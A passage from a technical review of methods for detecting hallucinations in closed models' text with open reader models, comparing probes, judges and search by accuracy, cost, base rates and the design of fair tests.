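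$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_k \lVert v_{k+1} - A_{\text{false}}\,v_k\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2} - \Big(\sum_k \lVert v_{k+1} - A_{\text{true}}\,v_k\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

A negative score means that the matrix from hallucinated text predicts the new text better.

The vectors in Wilson and Akrout's method are final-layer hidden states from open models such as Llama 3 8B, although they call the method black-box. It is another reader-based detector, with a different classifier in place of the linear probe, and it also needs labels.

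In a test on sentences from 32 biographies, the method's area under the precision-recall curve for false sentences was 0.853 with Llama 3, compared with 0.820 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.730 for guessing. SelfCheckGPT did slightly better at identifying accurate sentences, and the comparison used one of its weaker versions.

On FELM, a collection that includes science and mathematics, the method's balanced accuracy was 68.4%, against 67.1% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 used as a judge. Wilson and Akrout picked the cut-off that gave their method its best score, so a lead of 1.3 points is little evidence that it is the better detector. They also reached 99.3% on HaluEval's summaries, where ChatGPT's style alone may be enough to identify the false ones.

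### Looking the claims up

A search engine can supply facts that the reader never learned. If a local newspaper's website gives Reiter's birth year as 2004, a search-based checker can confirm that date, while a probe might flag it as unfamiliar. When the writer has learned many more facts than a small reader, this is a stronger argument for search than any of the accuracy figures for judges.

The drawback is the price. Han and colleagues reported in 2025 that checking 1,000 claims cost $6.60. At that rate, checking a GPT-4o-mini biography of about 46 claims would cost roughly 30 cents, and checking a million of them would cost about $300,000.

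A service can use a probe to decide which claims to check by search. Suppose 150 of 1,000 claims are false, and the probe catches 72% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, like the best LoRA probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Suppose also that search catches 81% of the false claims it checks and wrongly rejects 16% of the true ones, the rates Obeso and colleagues measured for their labelling system.

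| | Claims looked up | Search cost | False claims caught | True claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on everything | 1,000 | $6.60 | about 121 | 136 |
| Search on flagged claims only | 193 | $1.27 | about 87 | about 14 |

The filter cuts the cost by four-fifths and removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets 42 false claims through without a search. These estimates combine figures from different experiments and assume that the probe and the search make independent errors. Their errors are probably correlated, because an obscure true fact is both unfamiliar to the model reading it and hard to confirm online. If so, there would be more than 14 false alarms.

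Qin and colleagues tried a different rule. They counted claims with a score above a high cut-off as true and those below a low one as false, and sent only the uncertain claims in between to search. This raised the probe's balanced accuracy on LongFact from 74.4% to 81.1%. But they counted every claim sent to search as correctly classified, so a detector that sent every claim to search would score 100%.

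If only uncertain cases are sent to a search engine, a false claim that looks familiar to the reader model may get a confident score and never be checked. Rathmayr and colleagues found that forwarding only uncertain responses from one detector to another gave a lower F1 than averaging the two scores for every response. However, their second detector had no outside information, so a search engine might do better in its place.

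### What each method costs to run

| Method | Extra work for each text | Labelled text needed | What it can check the text against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or LoRA probe | One reader pass | Yes | The reader's training and any supplied source |
| Fine-tuned judge with a yes-or-no answer | One reader pass | Yes | The same |
| Untuned judge | One pass, or more if it writes out its reasoning | No | The judge's training and any supplied source |
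| Repeated answers | Several more answers from the writer, plus comparisons | No | The writer's other answers |
| Search | Splitting into claims, searches and further model calls | No | Web pages |

To produce a single score per response, a probe needs about as much computation as a fine-tuned judge of the same size, unless the software stops running the model at the layer the probe reads. Rathmayr and colleagues read the hidden states halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, so stopping there would skip about half of the computation.

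Probing saves more computation when the user needs to know where the errors are. A token-level probe can score every token in one pass, but a yes-or-no judge needs a separate question for each sentence. Parchiev and colleagues instead had their judges write tags around the suspicious passages, which takes another step for every token written. On a collection of answers with marked errors, the best probe and the fine-tuned Qwen judge had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.760 and 0.758. The judge marked the boundaries more accurately. Its spans overlapped the labeled error spans by 69% on average, compared with at most 61% for the probes.

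A probe also gives a continuous score, so a service can move the cut-off to suit its budget for searches or human review. The service can use a local judge's probability of "Yes" in the same way, but can do this with a closed judge only if the provider returns token probabilities.

The probe's score still has to be interpreted with care, because in tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, predicted probabilities differed from actual hallucination rates by 7 to 9 percentage points on average. For the two writer models that hallucinated in about 10% of responses, F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 was about 0.40, compared with 0.763 for the best probe on all writer models together.

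An open reader can also run on the service's own machines, which is an advantage over a closed judge when medical or legal text can't go to another company. A fine-tuned open judge has the same advantage.

### Choosing by situation

If a source document and thousands of labelled responses are available, a fine-tuned judge is the best choice on current evidence. A LoRA probe might match it, but a frozen linear probe probably won't. Parchiev and colleagues recommend probes when labels are scarce, because a probe has far fewer parameters to fit. With no labels, an untuned judge such as GPT-5.4-mini is the better starting point. Bouke's method is an alternative for text that has to stay in-house, and it needs little compute.

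When there is no source to check the text against, a probe makes most sense for marking suspicious names and dates in large amounts of long text. Its training labels should come from similar text. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Training on more short answers did not close the gap.

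If the closed model has learned many more facts than any open model the service can afford to run, neither a better probe nor a fine-tuned judge can supply the missing facts. For a short question with one answer, it is worth trying to ask the closed model several times and compare its answers. For a long biography, looking up the flagged claims is more practical. Where a missed error could do serious harm, the service should look up every claim.

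A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a better service, so testing the whole system is worthwhile. Parchiev and colleagues tested assistants with long-term memory, using detectors to withhold the most suspicious 20% of their answers. The probes read the answering model's own hidden states, and GPT-5.4-mini was the judge. For one memory system, accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 62.4% to 71.7% with the probe and 68.8% with the judge. For another, it fell from 50.2% to 50.0% with the probe but rose to 56.2% with the judge.

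## Whether the results carry over to today's closed models

GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, appears to be the newest closed model whose text has been used in a published test of a reader-based detector. Most of the other closed models in these tests date from 2022 or 2023.

| Closed writer | Date of the model | Who tested it | Did the reader get a source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Han and colleagues | No |
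| ChatGPT | 2022–23 | Han and colleagues; Yeh and colleagues | No |
| PerplexityAI | 2022–23 | Han and colleagues | No |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | June 2023 | Rathmayr and colleagues; Singh and colleagues; Yeh, Li and Mallick | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Han and colleagues | No |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | Tan and colleagues | Yes |

(O'Neill and colleagues also used text from a closed OpenAI model, but they had told it to insert the errors.)

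There seems to be no published test on a closed model released in 2026. The papers from that year reuse old text. Singh and colleagues published in May 2026 and Rathmayr and colleagues in October, but the only closed models either paper names as writers are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers keep reusing collections such as RAGTruth because labelling errors by hand is slow. Newer collections may leave out closed models. The software behind *OpenHalDet*, for example, generates each response and collects the hidden states in the same step, which works only if the writing model's weights are available.

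An unfamiliar writing style may not matter much, since leaving a writer model out of training lowered the AUROC of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes by at most about 0.02. Bigger problems could be that newer writer models rarely hallucinate and that much of their input never reaches the reader model.

### Rare errors and false alarms

On long text, the best LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues catch roughly 70% of invented items at a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If a share $\pi$ of all items is invented, the share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

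$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.7\,\pi}{0.7\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

For 1,000 items, this gives:

| Invented items | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 20 (2%) | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

The same detector has the same AUROC in both rows, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common inventions are. But in the second row, someone who looked up every flagged detail would find seven sound ones for each invention. For half of the flags to be correct when 2% of details are invented, a detector that still caught 70% of the inventions could wrongly flag only 1.4% of the sound details.

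The example is probably generous to a separate reader, since those probes were checking text by the same model they read.

Rathmayr and colleagues saw F1 fall from 0.76 on all six writers together to about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Much of that drop could come from the rarity of bad responses alone. Suppose a probe catches 77% of bad responses and wrongly flags 13% of sound ones. Its F1 is about 0.76 when 35% of responses are bad, as in the whole test set, but about 0.51 when 9.3% are, as with GPT-4. The rest of the drop may reflect the probe's lower AUROC on these two writers. Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised F1 on them to between 0.56 and 0.58.

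A service can move the cut-off, but to do this well it needs a rough idea of how common errors are. Suppose a detector's score $p$ is an accurate probability on text in which 20% of items are invented. If that share falls to 2% and nothing else changes, the correct probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{0.02/0.98}{0.20/0.80}$$

The last fraction is about 1/12, so an item with a score of 0.5 has only a 7.5% chance of being invented. The chance reaches 50% at a score of 0.92. Raising the cut-off to 0.92 would remove many false alarms but miss more inventions.

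### How often leading models guess

The right value of $\pi$ for today's closed models isn't obvious. There are current figures for something related, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't have the right one. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a quiz. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. The topics cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

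$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. On the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate is 4%, for two settings of Google's Gemini 4 models. (The firm removed questions that had become too easy when it launched this version in October, so the September figures may not be strictly comparable.)

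The hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so it can be high for a model that is seldom wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the test, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

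Even the 12% isn't an estimate of how much of Fable's ordinary text is false. The firm deliberately keeps the quiz difficult, while many everyday requests concern well-known facts. A model writing a biography can also leave out a birth date it never learned, whereas a quiz question is about one particular fact.

The rate does affect how rare inventions are. In a hypothetical biography, the writer has learned 96% of the details called for. If it guesses wrongly at half of the details it hasn't learned and omits the rest, about 2% of all the details called for are invented, much as in the second row of the table above. If it guesses wrongly at only 4% of those it hasn't learned, about 0.16% are invented, and barely 1% of the detector's flags would be correct. Two closed models with the same knowledge could therefore need very different cut-offs.

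The errors that remain may also be harder to detect. The probes of Cheang and colleagues were much worse at detecting errors that came from learned associations than at detecting plain guesses. If newer models decline to answer where older ones guessed, a larger share of their errors may come from learned associations. Nobody seems to have tested this with an open model reading a current closed model's text.

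### Context the reader doesn't receive

A probe on an older open model may flag a newer closed model's correct statements about recent events as hallucinations. Suppose Anna Reiter became a minister in March 2026 and a closed model correctly mentions it. GPT-6 Astra could have learned this in training, since its knowledge runs to April 2026 according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Llama 3.1, a reader in several of the tests, came out in July 2024 and couldn't have, so a probe on it may flag the appointment as invented. Ferrando and colleagues found this kind of reaction in a model given real songs released after its training.

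Builders can switch to a newer reader, but a closed model with web search can still report events from after that reader was trained. If the service doesn't return links to the pages it used, the reader has only the claim itself. If it does, the builder can download the pages and give them to the reader, and the task becomes comparing the claim with a source.

Detectors trained on short sources may not work on much longer ones. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to a million tokens, but the longest input Rathmayr and colleagues tested had only about 2,700. They say they didn't test long inputs, languages other than English, or specialist fields such as medicine and law.

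Singh and colleagues ran into the problem with much shorter texts. They trained their detectors on source documents cut to 1,200 characters, then tested them on another collection whose sources averaged about 3,000 characters. The seven detectors' balanced accuracy was between 67% and 70%, which is 5 to 8 percentage points below that of MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against a source. They attribute this shortfall to the difference in length. For two of their eighteen kinds of measurement, values that had indicated a hallucination in training indicated a sound answer in testing. They expect longer training sources and two more datasets to close most of the gap, but they hadn't tried this.

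The open model may also lack private documents and system prompts (the instructions a service adds before the user's message) that the closed model had. How much of this material it can be given depends on who runs the detector. A company can supply the database records and instructions that its own assistant used. A journalist checking a copied answer usually has neither, and may not know whether the closed model searched the web.

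The services also withhold some or all of the writer's reasoning, which might reveal that it considered two birth years and picked one.

### A separate model that reads the reasoning

One experiment comes close to testing what a reader could do with that reasoning. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) observe that long reasoning contains many irrelevant or repeated steps, which make errors harder to detect. Their method measures how much attention the answer's last token gives to each step. It uses these measurements to train a small network that rearranges the steps' hidden states so that useful steps are close together and the others are scattered. For a new answer, it removes the 70% of steps farthest from their neighbours.

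When Qwen3-8B processed its own reasoning on TruthfulQA, removing these steps raised an ordinary probe's AUROC from 0.804 to 0.864. This version requires the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

For writers without accessible hidden states, Fang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as a reader. It received the question and the writer's reasoning, and its attention and hidden states determined which steps to remove. The shortened reasoning then went back to the writer, which stated in words how certain it was of its answer. That stated certainty was the detection score. The writers were two open 8B models, treated as if they were closed. The AUROCs were:

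| Writer and task | Full reasoning | Steps removed using Qwen3-32B | Steps removed using the writer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.566 | 0.599 | 0.619 |
| The same, mathematics | 0.697 | 0.743 | 0.761 |
| The same, programming | 0.791 | 0.821 | 0.845 |
| The same, multi-step questions | 0.509 | 0.568 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.504 | 0.584 | 0.611 |
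| The same, mathematics | 0.572 | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| The same, programming | 0.789 | 0.821 | 0.839 |
| The same, multi-step questions | 0.638 | 0.676 | 0.695 |

The separate reader improved detection in all eight cases, by 0.03 to 0.08, which was 55% to 75% of the gain from using the writer's own hidden states. Using the reader's internal states also worked better than asking it directly. When Fang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B which of Qwen3-8B's steps to keep on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.509, compared with 0.584 when they used its attention and hidden states.

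The method is still some way from being a detector for today's closed models. It needs the full reasoning, which those services withhold, and a summary written for users may not contain the same steps. The reader was also four times as large as the writers, whereas a reader for a leading closed model would probably be smaller than that model. In the paper's main experiments, Qwen3-32B also judged which answers were correct, so its mistakes may have affected both the labels and the choice of steps. The reader only shortened the reasoning, and no probe on its hidden states was used to predict whether an answer was wrong.

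### A fair test

A test on current closed models should include recent models from several companies, because most of the closed models whose text has been tested so far came from OpenAI. The prompts should resemble ordinary requests. Prompts that ask for as many details as possible, like those Obeso and colleagues used, probably make hallucinations more common than they are in everyday use.

Such a test has to be large because invented details are rare. If 2% of names, dates and other details are invented, researchers have to label about 5,000 details to find 100 invented ones. Even then, a measured catch rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, or more if many of the invented details came from the same few answers.

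The labels also have to be much better than those used so far. If 20 of 1,000 details were invented, a labelling system as accurate as Obeso and colleagues' was on planted errors would flag about 16 of them, but would also wrongly flag about 155 true details. If its mistakes were random, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of only about 0.54 against these labels.

By the same calculation, if the labels had random mistakes at those rates, even a perfect detector would score at most about 0.82, however common inventions were. But the LoRA probes for the two Llama models scored 0.89 and 0.90 against this system's labels. Either the labels are more accurate on real answers than they were in the planted-error test, or the probes have learned to predict some of the labelling system's mistakes, for instance by flagging true but obscure details that a search can't confirm.

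To avoid this, researchers could count a detail as invented only if a search finds something that contradicts it, or if a person establishes that what it describes doesn't exist. They would put details that nobody can confirm or refute in a separate group. Each label would cost more, and the separate group might be large for obscure subjects, but flagging a detail that is merely hard to look up would no longer count as a correct detection.

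The researchers would then use each label for readers of several sizes, all with equal training data. For each reader, they would separate the true details it had learned from those it had not. They would also need to divide the false details, because a reader may accept some of them. *D-Score* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it defines a "model-internal hallucination" as an unsupported claim to which the model itself assigns little belief.

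Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of the true details its reader has learned and 22% of those it hasn't. If the reader has learned 60% of the true details in the text, the overall false-alarm rate is $0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 22\% = 10\%$. With a writer that has learned more, the reader might have learned only 40% of them, and the rate would rise to 14%. If 2% of all details are invented and the detector catches 70% of those, its precision would fall from 12.5% to about 9% with the same detector. A service could use the two separate rates to estimate how the detector would perform on another writer's text, which it couldn't do from one writer's overall rate alone.

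The effect of context that the open model doesn't see needs a separate test. Researchers could have the closed model answer using web search, then run the open model once on the answer alone and once on the answer with the pages the closed model used. The difference in false alarms would show the effect of leaving out the pages. Researchers could run the same test with system prompts and private documents they had written themselves.

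Researchers should also fit the probes on text from older writer models and fix the cut-off before looking at the new model's labels, because a service that adopts a newly released model will have to do the same. They should report AUROC, the share of hallucinations caught, and the number of false flags per page for each writer model.
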